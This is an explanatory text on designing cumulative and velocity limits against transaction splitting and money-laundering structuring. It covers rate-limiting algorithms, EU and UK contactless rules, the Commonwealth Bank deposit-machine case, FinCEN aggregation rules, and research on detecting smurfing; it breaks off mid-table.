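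## How cumulative and velocity limits work and what they guarantee

Auditors usually find a split after the company has paid, but a cumulative limit can stop one before the money leaves. A velocity limit covers a window such as a day or a month, so how much can still get through depends on how the software handles the start and end of the window and how long the splitter is willing to wait.

### Four ways to keep a running total

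Suppose the company with the $10,000 approval rule now also requires approval once a day's payments to one supplier exceed $10,000. An employee wants to pay a supplier $48,000 in pieces without involving the manager. In the formulas below, *L* is the limit ($10,000 here) and *W* is the length of the window (24 hours here).

The simplest method is a counter that returns to zero at midnight. The software stores the total paid so far that day and allows a new payment if the total including it is at most *L*. No calendar day can exceed $10,000, but the employee can pay $10,000 at 23:59 and another $10,000 at 00:01, which is 2*L* in two minutes. A period of length *t* can overlap with at most ⌈*t* / *W*⌉ + 1 calendar days, so the most that can get through is:

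(⌈*t* / *W*⌉ + 1) × *L*

*Rate Limiting Strategies*, the documentation for the limits software library, recommends this kind of counter when speed and low memory use are critical and occasional bursts are acceptable.

With an exact moving window, the software keeps a list of the time and amount of every payment in the last 24 hours, rather than resetting a total at midnight. It allows a new payment only if that payment and those on the list add up to at most *L*. The total for any 24-hour period therefore can't exceed *L*, whenever the period begins. This is because, before allowing the last payment in the period, the software added it to all payments from the previous 24 hours, which include the others in the period, and the sum was at most *L*. A longer period of length *t* divides into ⌈*t* / *W*⌉ stretches of at most *W* = 24 hours, so at most ⌈*t* / *W*⌉ × *L* can get through.

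The list needs an entry for every payment. This is manageable for a company that makes 1,000 payments a month, but burdensome for a website that has to count millions of requests. Scrimba, a coding school, says the method uses few resources when limits are small and many when they are large.

The internet company Cloudflare faced this problem when it limited requests to its customers' websites. In Cloudflare's *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, the solution is to estimate the moving total from two counters, one for the current window and one for the window before it. If *P* is the previous window's total, *C* is the current window's total so far, and *x* is the fraction of the current window that has passed, the estimate is:

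(1 − *x*) × *P* + *C*

Upstash, a database company, gives an example with a limit of 10 requests a minute. A user made four requests in the previous minute and has made five in the first 15 seconds of this one. Three-quarters of the previous minute still falls within the last 60 seconds, so the software counts three of the four earlier requests. Adding the five new ones gives an estimate of eight, which is below the limit, so the software allows the next request.

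This assumes that activity in the previous window was evenly spread, and a splitter can make sure that it was not. If the employee pays $10,000 just before midnight, the software at first allows nothing more. By noon it counts only half of that payment, so the employee can pay another $5,000. By late evening the employee can have paid almost another $10,000, which makes nearly $20,000 in slightly less than 24 hours. In general, a period of length *t* can contain at most:

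*L* × (1 + *t* / *W*)

The estimate can also be too high. If the company pays a supplier $10,000 at 00:05 on Monday and makes no further payments to it, the true 24-hour total at noon on Tuesday is zero. The software still counts $5,000 and would block a legitimate payment of $6,000.

A token bucket is an allowance that refills at a steady rate. The software stores the current balance and the time it last updated it. When a payment arrives, the software adds what has accumulated since then, up to a maximum of *B*, and allows the payment if the balance covers it. It then subtracts the amount. A period of length *t* can begin with at most *B* in the bucket and gain at most *r* × *t*, where *r* is the refill rate, so the most that can get through is:

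*B* + *rt*

A bucket of $10,000 that refills at $10,000 a day allows up to $20,000 in 24 hours, which people who set such limits may not expect. A bucket of $5,000 that refills at $5,000 a day would guarantee no more than $10,000, but it would block any payment above $5,000, even after a week without spending. Cloudflare decided against a bucket partly because its two settings are hard to tune.

The table compares the methods for the $48,000, assuming that the employee times each payment as well as possible.

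| Method | What the software stores | Most in a few minutes | Most in 24 hours | Shortest time to pay $48,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-transaction limit only | Nothing | No limit | No limit | Minutes |
| Counter reset at midnight | The day's total | $20,000 | $20,000 | 3 days and 2 minutes |
| Exact moving window | Every payment in the last 24 hours | $10,000 | $10,000 | 4 days |
| Approximate moving window | Two totals | About $10,000 | Almost $20,000 | 3.8 days |
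| Bucket of $10,000, refilled at $10,000 a day | A balance and a time | About $10,000 | $20,000 | 3.8 days |

With the midnight counter, the employee pays $10,000 at 23:59 on the first day, $10,000 on each of the next three days, and $8,000 at 00:01 on the fifth. The exact window delays the last payment by less than a day, so the choice of method matters little against an employee who can wait. It matters more against a thief with a stolen card or a malfunctioning program, because somebody may notice within hours. By then the company could have lost $20,000 with the midnight counter, but no more than $10,000 with the exact window.

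### Longer windows for patient splitters

A limit of $10,000 a day still permits $300,000 in 30 days, because the allowance renews each day. A short window restricts how much can leave in a burst, but restricting a series of small payments spread over weeks requires a longer window.

The company can apply several windows at once and allow a payment only if it passes all of them. Suppose it keeps the limit of $10,000 a day for each supplier and adds limits of $40,000 in 30 days and $150,000 over the supplier's lifetime. If the daily and 30-day limits use exact moving windows, the total over *t* days cannot exceed the smallest of three amounts:

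min(10,000 × ⌈*t*⌉, 40,000 × ⌈*t* / 30⌉, 150,000)

| Period | Daily limit alone | All three limits | Limit that decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $10,000 | $10,000 | Daily |
| 7 days | $70,000 | $40,000 | 30-day |
| 30 days | $300,000 | $40,000 | 30-day |
| 90 days | $900,000 | $120,000 | 30-day |
| 365 days | $3,650,000 | $150,000 | Lifetime |

Under these limits, the $48,000 takes 30 days instead of four, because the last $8,000 has to wait until the first payment drops out of the 30-day window. An employee who pays one $9,600 invoice a week stays within the daily limit, but the fifth invoice would bring the 30-day total to $48,000, so it goes to the manager. With a 30-day limit of $20,000, the third invoice would go to the manager.

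The formula gives an upper limit, and the true maximum is sometimes lower. For 31 days it gives $80,000, but someone who uses the whole 30-day allowance in the first four days regains only $10,000 of it at a time, and could pay no more than $60,000 in that time. A limit that reset each calendar month would allow $80,000 in the eight days around the end of a month.

Some combinations make one of the limits redundant. A 30-day limit of $300,000 would never stop a payment that the daily limit had allowed, and a 30-day limit of $8,000 would make the daily limit irrelevant. The limits also need to fit honest spending. A supplier who receives $3,000 a month reaches the lifetime limit after 50 months, and somebody must then decide whether to raise it. This is inconvenient, but it ensures that a manager reviews the relationship every few years. Waiting does not get around a lifetime limit, but someone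 who can register a new supplier can start again from zero.

### Low-value card payments

A running total can also reset when the customer proves their identity, instead of at a set time. Banks in the European Union normally have to apply strong customer authentication to electronic payments, checking two independent proofs of identity, such as a card and its PIN. *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the EU's technical standards for payments, lets them skip the check for a contactless payment of up to €50, as long as contactless payments since the last check either total no more than €150 or number no more than five.

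For a thief who has the card but not the PIN, this works as a lifetime limit, because only a new identity check restores the allowance, however long the thief waits.

The word "or" makes the limit higher than it looks. According to *Contactless payments at point of sale*, the European Banking Authority's answer to a bank, a provider may choose to apply only the total or only the count. A bank that counts payments can therefore let through five payments of €50, totalling €250. The EU has a similar exemption for remote payments, such as those made online, and the UK inherited both exemptions.

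| Exemption | Limit per payment | Limit on the total | Most that five payments can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, contactless | €50 | €150 | €250 |
| EU, remote | €30 | €100 | €150 |
| UK, contactless, until March 2026 | £100 | £300 | £500 |
| UK, remote | £25 | £85 | £125 |

A bank that used only the total would have the opposite gap, because a thief could make 30 payments of €5 with no limit on their number. Applying both conditions would hold the thief to at most five payments and €150 in total, but customers who make many small purchases would have to enter their PIN more often.

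The wording on the total is loose as well. It limits the total of "previous" payments, so on a literal reading somebody who has already made three payments of €50 could make a fourth and reach €200. In its answer, the EBA treats €150 as the limit on all the payments together, including the new one. Programmers can easily make the same mistake. If software checks the total against the limit before adding the new payment, the total can exceed the limit by up to one full payment.

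The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) removed the contactless limits on 19 March 2026. Its *Technical Standards (Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication)* (2025) now allow a bank to skip the identity check for any contactless payment it identifies as low-risk. Banks can still use a maximum payment and a running total to judge the risk, and Retail Systems' *Contactless card limits scrapped* reported that they were not changing their limits immediately. But banks now set these limits themselves, and the regulation no longer guarantees any particular maximum.

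### The Commonwealth Bank's deposit machines

In May 2012, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced machines that counted cash deposits and credited them at once, so a customer could send the money abroad immediately. Each machine accepted up to 200 notes at a time, or A$20,000 in A$100 notes, and the bank set no daily limit, according to the *Amended Statement of Claim* (2017) by AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency. AUSTRAC sued the bank after criminal groups had used the machines to launder money.

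The Commonwealth Bank of Australia later agreed with AUSTRAC on many of the facts and published them with its settlement in *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018). Customers deposited A$868,825 through the first five machines in May 2012. Five years later, the bank had 805 machines, which took in about A$1.7 billion in a month.

AUSTRAC alleged that between June 2014 and February 2016, about A$44.8 million in cash went through the machines into accounts that featured in money-laundering prosecutions. Of this, A$26.8 million arrived in 3,351 deposits below the A$10,000 reporting threshold, averaging about A$8,000 each. One group made 2,525 deposits totalling A$20.6 million into 30 accounts, 29 of them in false names. All but 63 of these deposits were below the threshold.

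On 14 April 2015, the bank reported to AUSTRAC that 16 of the group's accounts showed a pattern of structuring. According to AUSTRAC, another A$9.24 million in cash went into 15 of those accounts by the end of June. When the bank decided to close one of them, it gave the customer 30 days' notice, and another A$49,880 was deposited in the next two weeks. Reporting an account gives investigators information, but the machine still accepts deposits until someone blocks the account.

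In December 2015, AUSTRAC told several banks that the lack of daily limits, together with anonymous deposits, was a "significant vulnerability". In July 2016, the Commonwealth Bank judged that its transaction monitoring made the remaining risk low. It set no limit until November 2017, after AUSTRAC had sued the bank.

The new limit was A$20,000 a day per card, and it applied only to deposits into personal accounts made with the bank's own cards. Depositors could use any number of cards to pay into one account, so five cards would have allowed A$100,000 a day. In April 2018, the bank changed to a limit of A$10,000 a day for each account, with higher limits for some business customers. Adding up deposits by account instead of by card stopped depositors from avoiding the limit by using more cards, which shows that a cumulative limit's effect depends on which transactions the bank adds together.

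On 30 June 2015, according to AUSTRAC, the group sent A$897,709 to Hong Kong from 14 accounts, using cash deposited that day and the day before. Under the later limit of A$10,000 a day for each account, those accounts could have taken in at most A$280,000 in two days. The group would have needed 45 accounts to move the same amount as quickly.

But the limit would have done little against slower deposits. One account in a false name received A$1.34 million in cash over 199 days, or about A$6,700 a day on average. A limit of A$10,000 a day would have allowed up to A$1.99 million over the same period, so the group could have deposited the whole amount by spreading it more evenly. A further limit of A$50,000 in 30 days would have capped the account's deposits at A$350,000.

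The bank accepted that earlier daily limits would have disrupted the laundering. "Disrupted" is a fair word, because the group could have continued but would have needed more time and more false identities. Several of AUSTRAC's figures remain allegations. The Federal Court of Australia's *Chief Executive Officer of the Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre* (2018) notes that AUSTRAC did not pursue the contraventions the bank had denied. The court ordered the bank to pay the A$700 million the two sides had agreed on, for failures that included the missing limits and late or missing reports.

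### When the software miscounts

The bounds above hold only if every transaction is added to the total exactly once and in time. Transactions can easily be left out, as happened with the Commonwealth Bank's reports. The bank's software found large cash deposits by searching for two transaction codes. In November 2012, staff introduced a third code to remove an error message on the bank's website, and nobody added it to the search. Over almost three years, the bank failed to report on time 53,506 deposits of A$10,000 or more, worth A$624.7 million in total. These were about 95 percent of all such deposits through the bank's deposit machines. The bank found the fault only after AUSTRAC asked about two missing reports.

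A cumulative limit that used the same search would have counted almost none of that money. A simple precaution is to compare the software's total each day with a figure from another source, such as the cash staff remove from the machines.

Simultaneous payments can get past a cumulative limit. Suppose the limit is $10,000 and two payments of $9,600 arrive at the same moment. Both checks read a total of zero and approve the payment, so the company pays $19,200. If one check's result then overwrites the other's, the recorded total is only $9,600. Ten simultaneous payments could send out $96,000. Scrimba warns that requests which arrive together can each read an outdated count unless the update is atomic, meaning that no other request can come between its steps. The software must read the total, compare it with the limit and add the payment as one operation.

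Cloudflare's storage system could do this only for simple operations, such as adding one to a counter, which was another reason for not using a bucket. Software with only that ability can add the payment first, check the new total, and subtract the payment if the total is too high. This method never exceeds the limit, but it may refuse payments that would have fit. Two $6,000 payments added at nearly the same time could bring the total to $12,000 and both be refused, although there was room for one. Companies that run the check on several servers also need one shared total, because four servers with their own counters would allow four times the limit.

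If a refund restores the allowance, an employee can buy goods for $9,600, return them and buy again, all day. The net total never exceeds $9,600, which is acceptable if the company only wants to limit its possible loss, but not if the limit is meant to prevent money laundering, where the movement of the money is the problem. When US banks report cash transactions, they avoid this by never subtracting withdrawals from deposits.

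Refunds can also let an employee spend more than the limit on a later day. If a supplier refunds Monday's $9,600 on Tuesday and the software subtracts it from Tuesday's total, the employee can spend $19,600 on Tuesday. The software should subtract the refund from the total for Monday, when the company made the purchase. It should also wait to subtract the refund until the money is back in the company's account, since a dishonest supplier could record a refund and send the money to the employee.

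**Time zones.** A counter that resets at midnight must use the same midnight for everyone. If a company totals payments by the payer's local date, staff in New York can use up Monday's allowance while colleagues in Sydney, where it is already Tuesday, use Tuesday's. For much of the day, they can spend two days' allowances together. The company can avoid this by using a single time zone for every office, or a moving window, as long as the software takes the time from its own clock and not from the user's device.

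The software has to add each payment to the running total when it approves the payment, and subtract it if the payment fails. A card payment often takes a day or more to settle, which is when the money changes hands. If the total includes only settled payments, someone can make any number of payments before the first one appears in it. A daily limit of $10,000 checked two days late would not have slowed the $48,000 at all. Counting payments at approval inconveniences honest users when a hotel or petrol station reserves more than the final bill, because the reserved amount uses up their allowance until the business releases it.

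### What a limit costs honest users

A limit that stops a thief will also stop some honest customers, and what they have to do next matters as much as the amount of the limit. A shopper who reaches a contactless limit enters a PIN, which takes a few seconds. If a deposit machine has a limit of A$10,000 a day, a restaurant owner with A$25,000 in takings from a long weekend has to visit it on three days or go to a branch. Under the company's 30-day limit, a buyer who spends $40,000 in the first four days has to ask the manager about every further purchase from that supplier for most of the month.

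The FCA's *Contactless Payment Limits* (2025) put contactless fraud at £41.5 million in 2023, out of £708.7 million for all unauthorised payments. The FCA's *Proposed contactless changes could increase convenience for consumers* (2025) gives a rate of about 1.3p for every £100 spent, against 6p for unauthorised fraud in general. The FCA also modelled higher limits of £150 per payment and £450 in total. Payment Expert (2025) reported that fraud could rise by up to £31.3 million a year under these limits if banks, customers and thieves behaved as they did after the 2021 increase.

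The limits may be the reason the rate is low, so the low rate does not show that they were unnecessary. But they became tighter in real terms as prices rose after the FCA last raised them in 2021. An ordinary shopping trip became more likely to exceed £100, and a week's spending more likely to reach £300.

According to the FCA's *Handbook Notice No 136* (2025), 84 percent of the members of the public who responded opposed the plan to remove the limits, mainly because they expected more fraud, and many wanted to set their own limit. Most large banks already allow this, but fewer than 1 percent of the customers who could change their limit do so. People who write to a regulator are not typical customers, and the bank's default limit will apply to nearly everyone else.

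Banks were most eager to drop the cumulative limits. UK Finance, their trade association, reported broad support for this, though most of its members wanted to keep a common maximum for single payments. Their preference is understandable, because shops and customers need to know the maximum for one payment, but almost nobody keeps track of a running total, so the request for a PIN comes as a surprise. However, the running total stops a thief from making one £90 payment after another. According to the law firm Linklaters, the FCA also considered raising the total to £2,000 instead of removing it, which would have spared honest customers most of the PIN requests and kept a legal maximum.

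The FCA's main argument for trusting banks to set their own contactless limits is that they normally have to refund customers for unauthorised payments, so a bank that sets its limit too high loses its own money. The Commonwealth Bank, by contrast, earned A$11,066 in fees, by AUSTRAC's calculation, on the transfers of the group that deposited A$20.6 million, and the people harmed by drug trafficking could not charge the bank for that harm. It is reasonable to let the organisation that runs a system set the limit if it bears the loss, but if others do, a regulator has good reason to set the limit, or at least to require one.

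## Deciding which transactions to add together

A cumulative limit works only as well as the rule that decides which transactions to add together. If people can spread a sum over *k* principals that the rule counts separately, the effective limit is *k* times the stated one.

### One allowance for each principal

Without approval, an employee can pay each supplier up to $10,000 in a day, $40,000 in 30 days and $150,000 over the supplier's lifetime. Paying one supplier $48,000 therefore takes 30 days. If five suppliers are under common control, the employee can pay each of them $9,600 in a few minutes, which is the same $48,000 in total. The 30-day and lifetime limits do not prevent this, because the five suppliers together can receive $200,000 in 30 days and $750,000 over their lifetimes.

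If each principal can move at most *L* in one window, *k* principals can move at most *k* × *L*, and moving a total of *T* in that window takes at least ⌈*T* / *L*⌉ principals. Likewise, someone who runs ten AI agents and gives each its own budget of *L* can move up to 10 × *L* per window.

How large *k* can become depends mainly on how hard it is to add another principal. Adding a supplier, for example, may require a registered company, a bank account and a person willing to sign for both. Checks on new suppliers therefore strengthen the limit even if they never uncover a fraud, because they make each additional allowance harder to obtain.

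### When two companies count as one

To decide whether they must file a CTR, US banks add up a day's cash both by conductor (the person who hands it over) and by beneficiary (the person or business the conductor acts for). FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) illustrates the first method with a man who deposits $5,000 in his own account and, later that day, $6,000 in his employer's. If the bank knows that he made both deposits, it must file a CTR for $11,000, although neither account received more than $10,000.

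Counting by beneficiary is harder when one person owns several companies. FinCEN presumes that separately incorporated businesses are independent, so a bank should not combine their cash merely because they have the same owner. An owner of four incorporated restaurants that each deposit $9,000 on the same day can put in $36,000 without a report. (If the owner set up the companies to avoid CTRs, the deposits are still structuring.)

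A bank can set the presumption aside if it learns, in the ordinary course of business, that the companies do not operate separately. Signs of this include the companies sharing employees and an address, one company's account repeatedly paying another's expenses, and business accounts repeatedly paying the owner's personal bills. FinCEN adds that no single rule fits every situation. Once a bank decides that companies are not independent, it should combine their transactions from then on.

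The guidance followed a ruling, FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2001), about a "Mr. Smith" who owned three businesses that sold and serviced cash machines. Each business had its own tax number and bank account, and different employees withdrew cash for each. But if one account ran short, money from the others covered the shortfall, and one account paid the staff of all three. FinCEN told the bank to treat the withdrawals as one person's.

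| Cash deposits on one day | Does the bank add them together? |
|---|---|
| One person puts $5,000 in a personal account and $6,000 in an employer's account | Yes, if the bank knows that the same person made both |
| Employees of two companies deposit $6,000 and $5,000. The companies share an owner and an address and continually mix their funds | Yes, once the bank has decided that the companies are not independent |
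| Employees of two companies deposit $6,000 and $5,000. The companies share an owner but have separate staff, premises and finances | No |
| Two people put $6,000 and $5,000 in their own accounts on behalf of a third person | Only if the bank knows about the third person |

FinCEN's signs are well chosen, because an owner can avoid them only by paying for separate staff and premises and no longer moving money freely between the companies. Many honest family businesses also show these signs, but the only consequence for them is that a form is filed. A limit that blocked the deposits would need stronger evidence of a connection.

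Banks must find that evidence largely on their own. In August 2026, FinCEN permanently exempted US companies from reporting their owners to the government, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Some foreign companies registered in the US must still report, but only their non-US owners. The exemption removes one way officials could have learned that several suppliers or depositors belong to the same person.

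### Unclear rules and reports with 750 names

GAO interviewed representatives of 13 banks and credit unions for its 2024 review of CTRs, and many said that adding together transactions by the same conductor was a key difficulty. A conductor may not be a customer of the bank, and a teller who accepts $4,000 in the morning cannot know whether the same person will return with $7,000 in the afternoon.

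Banks differed in when they recorded the conductor of a cash transaction. Some always did, others started at a low amount such as $500, and three large banks recorded nobody below $10,000. If a stranger deposits the $4,000 and the $7,000 in two customers' accounts, a bank that records conductors from $500 can connect the deposits and must then report them. A bank that records conductors only above $10,000 doesn't know that one person made both deposits and files nothing, though it too may be following the rule as it understands it.

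Combining more transactions in one report did not always help investigators. One large bank described reports with more than 750 parties, and it splits such reports by region. A report could reach that size if, for example, a different employee deposited the takings at each branch of a chain of shops. Federal officials told GAO that large reports may combine unrelated transactions and make the money difficult to trace. More than half of the state and local agencies GAO interviewed also found such reports hard to use. Agencies open reports with many parties more often, but this may be only because a report with more names matches more searches.

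Representatives of two banks suggested adding up cash only by beneficiary, and no longer by conductor. The man with $5,000 of his own and $6,000 of his employer's would then not be reported, which seems right if he was just running two errands. But a courier who deposited $9,000 for each of five supposedly unconnected companies would also go unreported, and the shared courier may be the only sign that the companies are connected. GAO recommended that FinCEN simplify and clarify the rules, and FinCEN agreed.

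### Smurfing

Smurfs are people who each deposit or transfer small amounts for one principal, and they usually come from outside the criminal group. *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (Deprez, Baesens and colleagues, 2025) describes how criminals offer quick cash to young or financially vulnerable people and move money through accounts in those people's names. Legally, all of this would count as one principal's money, but in the banks' records it appears under many unrelated customers.

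Suppose ten people each deposit $9,000 in cash at a different bank and transfer it to one account at an eleventh. Each of the ten banks sees one deposit and one transfer. The eleventh receives the $90,000 electronically, so it files no CTR and has no record that the money began as cash. The payment system's operator can see ten transfers reach one account but not the deposits behind them. FinCEN receives reports from all the banks, but it learns about these deposits only if somebody reports one as suspicious.

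Deprez and colleagues measured how much of a payment network banks can see, using a simulation with 515,080 accounts. A bank knows about payments to and from its own clients, but not about payments between two accounts at other banks. The largest bank could see, on average, only 7 percent of the network within two payments of its clients. The 50 largest banks together could see 42 percent. The exact figures mean little for real banking, because the simulation spread the accounts over 30,528 banks, half of them with four clients or fewer.

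### Searching for money that spreads out and comes together

The ten transfers form a recognisable shape in a graph with accounts as points and payments as lines between them. Money that leaves one account, passes through several others and arrives in a single account forms a "scatter-gather" pattern. In the reverse pattern, "gather-scatter", money from many accounts collects in one account and then goes out to many others.

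Deprez and colleagues score each account by how closely its surroundings match the first shape. They take the accounts it deals with directly (the middle group) and the accounts one payment further away (the outer group), and calculate:

*S* = *a* − *w*

Here *a* is the share of possible links between the two groups that exist, and *w* is the same share for links within the groups. If an account pays ten others, and those ten all pay the same final account but not each other, then *a* is 1 and *w* is 0, so the score is 1, the maximum.

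An employer with ten staff who all pay the same electricity company would get the same score if the staff paid nobody else. If each of them also pays a different shop, the outer group has 11 accounts and only 20 of the 110 possible links between the groups exist, so the score drops to 0.18. Everyday spending thus protects honest people from false alarms, but it also protects smurfs who use their accounts for everyday spending.

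Tests on artificial networks support the same conclusion. Deprez and colleagues report the chance that a random laundering account scores higher than a random honest one; guessing would give 50 percent. The chance averaged about 88 percent when the smurfs' accounts had no other connections, but only 41 percent when the smurfs were existing accounts with ordinary payments. Models that combined the score with information about neighbouring accounts raised the lower figure to as much as 74 percent.

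Neural networks trained on past cases can do much better. On the simulated network of 515,080 accounts, 717 of the 1,000 accounts that one such model ranked highest were involved in laundering, compared with 16 of the simple score's top 1,000. The model also used amounts, currencies and numbers of payments, whereas the score uses only the links. However, bank staff can explain the score to an investigator, which is difficult with a neural network.

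### The limits of synthetic data

Researchers mostly test these methods on simulated payments, because banks can rarely share real ones and nobody could label those correctly when much laundering goes undetected. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *TransXion* that most simulations make the task too easy. These simulations typically insert laundering by copying a few fixed templates, such as a scatter-gather pattern, so a model can score well by learning to recognise the templates.

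TransXion contains about 3 million payments among 50,000 people and businesses, each with a profile that includes details such as typical spending. Chen and colleagues created the laundering by using a program to alter real illicit networks. The program added intermediaries, merged or split accounts, and changed amounts and times. It kept the changes plausible and was designed to make the laundering harder for a detection model to find.

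The task is to decide whether each payment is illicit. Models train on the earliest 60 percent of the data, and the test uses the latest 20 percent. Chen and colleagues report average precision, which approaches 1 when a model puts the illicit payments at the top of its list and the honest ones below. They ran the same five graph neural networks on TransXion and three older datasets:

| Dataset | Average precision, lowest to highest of the five models |
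|---|---|
| SAML-D | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| AMLSim | 0.46 to 0.73 |
| AMLWorld | 0.40 to 0.67 |
| TransXion | 0.27 to 0.35 |

A score on synthetic data depends heavily on how the data's makers imagined the launderers, so the SAML-D results alone don't show that the problem is solved. Comparing scores across datasets is not entirely fair, because average precision also tends to be lower when illicit payments are rarer. But when Chen and colleagues altered the laundering in AMLWorld and left the rest of the network alone, one model's score fell from 0.64 to between 0.43 and 0.51, depending on which detection model had guided the changes.

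That applies to TransXion too. Its simulated launderers adapt to a computer model, while real launderers adapt to what they believe banks look for, and nobody knows how closely the two agree. The methods may rank in the same order on real payments, but there is little reason to expect the same scores.

When Chen and colleagues gave four of the graph models information about the account holders, average precision rose for all of them, but only by 0.01 to 0.05. Such information can help because suddenly forwarding $9,000 is more unusual for a student than for a builder.

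### Adding together too little or too much

Narrow aggregation misses people who coordinate their transactions. Broad aggregation restricts unrelated people by making them share a limit. If a rule mistakenly counts *m* unrelated customers as one principal with a limit of *L*, their average allowance is *L* / *m*.

Suppose a bank limits cash deposits to $10,000 a day for each address. Someone who registers five companies at one office can then deposit $10,000 a day, instead of the $50,000 that a limit of $10,000 per company would allow. But 40 independent traders who rent desks in the same building would also have to share $10,000, an average of $250 each, and if the first to arrive deposited $10,000, the others couldn't deposit any cash that day.

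A bank can match its response to the strength of the link between transactions. It can refuse a deposit that takes one verified person over the limit, and have staff review deposits linked only by a shared address. Weak links produce many false alarms. In *Project Hertha*, a BIS Innovation Hub experiment with the Bank of England on simulated payments, only 5 percent of the 500 accounts that a model ranked as riskiest were legitimate. When the model flagged enough accounts to find 51 percent of the illicit ones, 73 percent of the flagged accounts were legitimate. That share of false alarms may be tolerable if staff check the flagged accounts, but not if the bank refuses transactions automatically.

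The company could also cap its total payments to all suppliers registered in the last 90 days, for example at $30,000 in any 30 days. If an employee then tried to send $9,600 to each of five new suppliers, the fourth payment would bring the total to $38,400 and go to the manager. This works however many suppliers the employee registers, and nobody has to find out who owns them. But payments to genuine new suppliers also count toward the cap, and an employee can escape it by registering suppliers and waiting 90 days.

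### How US banks share information

Banks cannot apply a single limit to everyone's combined cash, so they have to combine what they know about particular people. The main legal route in the United States is section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act. It lets financial institutions share information about suspected money laundering or terrorist activity and protects them from liability for doing so, according to a bulletin from the bank regulator OCC (2026).

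In June 2026, the U.S. Treasury announced updated guidance under which banks may also share information about suspected fraud. Its examples include video footage, IP addresses, and several accounts with the same or similar identifying details. Such matching details could reveal that one person is behind many principals. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud*, a bank may share such information even if it has no reason to think the information concerns the other bank's customers. Banks that uncover a scheme together can file a joint SAR. Sidley's *Beyond AML* notes that a joint SAR may show where the money went next.

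American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* reports that banks must register before they can take part in the programme, may use what they receive only for purposes such as fighting money laundering, and may not share a SAR or reveal that one exists. They may share the facts behind a SAR. The programme generally covers only institutions in the United States, although Clyde & Co's *FinCEN Issues New Guidance on Section 314(b) Information Sharing* (2026) notes that FinCEN issued separate guidance in 2025 to encourage voluntary sharing with foreign ones.

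For smurfing, the bigger problem is that banks start sharing information only once one of them suspects something. A bank that has seen one customer deposit $9,000 and transfer it has nothing unusual to share. The eleventh bank in the example sees ten similar transfers to one account, which might prompt it to ask the other ten banks where the money came from. Section 314(b) can therefore help banks work out the total once one of them notices something, but it does not give them a running total across banks.

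A payment system could do more than a single bank, because it handles transfers between many banks. Project Hertha tested this idea on 1.8 million simulated accounts at eight banks, with 2,000 laundering schemes. Each model flagged the 1 percent of accounts it rated riskiest. The banks working alone found 44 percent of the illicit accounts, and the payment system alone found 39 percent. Banks that also used the payment system's risk scores found 49 percent. For types of scheme that were new to the models, adding those scores raised the banks' detection rate from 33 to 41 percent.

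This gain is useful but modest, and half of the illicit accounts still went unnoticed. The simulation also left out business accounts, which launderers could use to make large flows look ordinary. Its laundering schemes came from published reports and experts' descriptions instead of observed cases.

### The privacy objection

Recognising that one principal is behind transactions in ten names requires data on where people live, which devices they use and whom they pay. Nearly all the people in such data are innocent. If one bank mistakenly links a customer to a smurfing network and tells other banks, the customer may lose several accounts without knowing why. In September 2026, regulators confirmed that banks may tell customers that an account restriction relates to suspected fraud, but customers can hardly correct a mistaken link without knowing who made it.

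The Project Hertha report argues that detection does not require much personal data. Its payment system used only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and pseudonyms for the sender and receiver, yet found nearly as many illicit accounts as the banks, which had full information on their own customers. Each bank received risk scores for its accounts without having to share its customers' private data with the payment system. The BIS, which ran Hertha, had earlier tested privacy-protecting techniques for monitoring within and across countries. It holds that privacy and the fight against laundering can support each other, given the right technology and law.

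The reply argues convincingly that an analyst looking for a pattern of payments does not need names. But someone who knows when a person was paid and how much could often identify that person despite a pseudonym, and many real payment systems already hold names and addresses. Pseudonyms also don't protect a trader who happens to share customers and suppliers with a smurfing network, because the bank turns the pseudonym back into a name before it closes the account. A member of staff who checks the link before the account is closed, and a way to challenge the result, would protect that trader.

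## Random review in proportion to amount

Cumulative limits fail when nobody knows that several transactions belong to one principal. Random review does not require this knowledge. If the chance of review rises with the amount in the right way, splitting a sum does not make it more likely that every piece escapes review, even if the pieces are spread across different people, accounts or months.

### A test for whether splitting pays

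Let *f*(*x*) be the scrutiny that a transaction of size *x* receives, such as the expected number of reviews. Splitting cannot reduce the total scrutiny if, for all amounts *x* and *y*:

*f*(*x* + *y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*)

This applies to any number of pieces, because splitting a sum into five means dividing a piece in two four times, and none of those divisions lowers the total.

The $10,000 approval rule fails the test because a payment of $19,200 gets one review, but two payments of $9,600 get none. Reviewing a random 5 percent of all payments passes the test, because two payments get twice the expected reviews of one. But a single payment of $48,000 then has only a 5 percent chance of review. Under a proportional rule, *f*(*x*) = *x* / *c* for some constant *c*, so the two sides of the test are equal and splitting makes no difference.

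However, a splitter wants to avoid review altogether, and splitting makes that more likely. Suppose the chance of review is *x* / $10,000, so the manager always reviews a $10,000 payment. If it is split into two $5,000 payments, each has an independent 50 percent chance of review. The expected number of reviews is still one, but there is now a 25 percent chance that the manager reviews neither payment.

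### A rule that splitting cannot beat

Let *q*(*x*) be the chance that a transaction of size *x* escapes review. If the reviewer makes an independent random draw for each transaction, two transactions both escape with probability *q*(*x*) × *q*(*y*). Splitting makes no difference if this equals the chance for the undivided sum:

*q*(*x* + *y*) = *q*(*x*) × *q*(*y*)

If larger transactions are to have a higher chance of review, the only functions that satisfy this equation have the form *q*(*x*) = exp(−*x* / *c*), where a smaller *c* means stricter review. The chance of review is therefore:

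*p*(*x*) = 1 − exp(−*x* / *c*)

When someone divides a total *V* into pieces, the chances of escape multiply and the exponents add up to −*V* / *c*. All the pieces escape with probability exp(−*V* / *c*), however many there are. (If *f*(*x*) stands for −ln *q*(*x*), it equals *x* / *c*, so this is the proportional rule again with a better measure of scrutiny.)

With *c* at $10,000, a total of $50,000 has about a 0.7 percent chance of escaping all review, while the manager reviews about 1 percent of $100 purchases. The table shows the same rule applied to the $48,000.

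| Payments | Chance of review for each | Expected reviews | Chance that all escape |
|---|---|---|---|
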